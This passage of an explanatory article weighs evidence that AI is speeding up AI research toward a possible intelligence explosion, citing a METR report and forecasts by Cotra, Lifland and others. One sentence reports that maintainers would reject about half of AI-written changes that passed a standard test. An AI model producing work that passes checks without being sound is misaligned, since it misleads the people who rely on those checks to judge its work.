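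A slowdown in outside inputs would be even more informative. If Anthropic's chip supply grew more slowly while its models kept improving at an increasing rate, the loop would have to account for more of the improvement. Without such a slowdown, the company could estimate the loop's effect by giving its teams different models and different amounts of compute. Neither the polls nor the index can show whether one more point of capability raises research productivity by the roughly 15 per cent that a self-sustaining loop would need.

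Measurements also have to cover work that is hard to grade. According to METR's *Notes*, METR researchers reported in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. The index may also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

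### How each side reads the report

People who expect an intelligence explosion see the report as evidence that the self-improvement loop is already running. Cotra argues that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the doubled pace, and that so far it has. If its help keeps growing faster than research gets harder, the pace will rise again, and Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of AI 2027, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

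Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The result exceeded what even worried people predicted, so their models of AI research probably underestimated something. But that could be a large temporary gain from putting AI agents to work, which wouldn't show that AI's help will keep growing.

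Rodriguez describes continued acceleration as two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Only the first step has happened, and METR's estimate of its length is uncertain. The later steps would also have to take less time than a single large training run does today.

Those who expect the growing difficulty of research to outweigh the gains from AI can cite Cotra's own arithmetic. If doubling the pace took about ten times as much labour, waiting for experiments and harder problems absorbed most of the extra labour. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again without more experimental compute would take another fourfold increase in labour, plus whatever is needed to make up for the ideas already used. Naam adds that Anthropic hasn't published data on real research tasks as detailed as OpenAI's, which showed slower progress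 than expected from benchmarks.

The report gives this camp less support on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more data, and it isn't confident in the result. Twelve months is also too short to show whether companies will run out of money for more chips, which would take several years. But the finding does count against the view that the loop will stall within a year.
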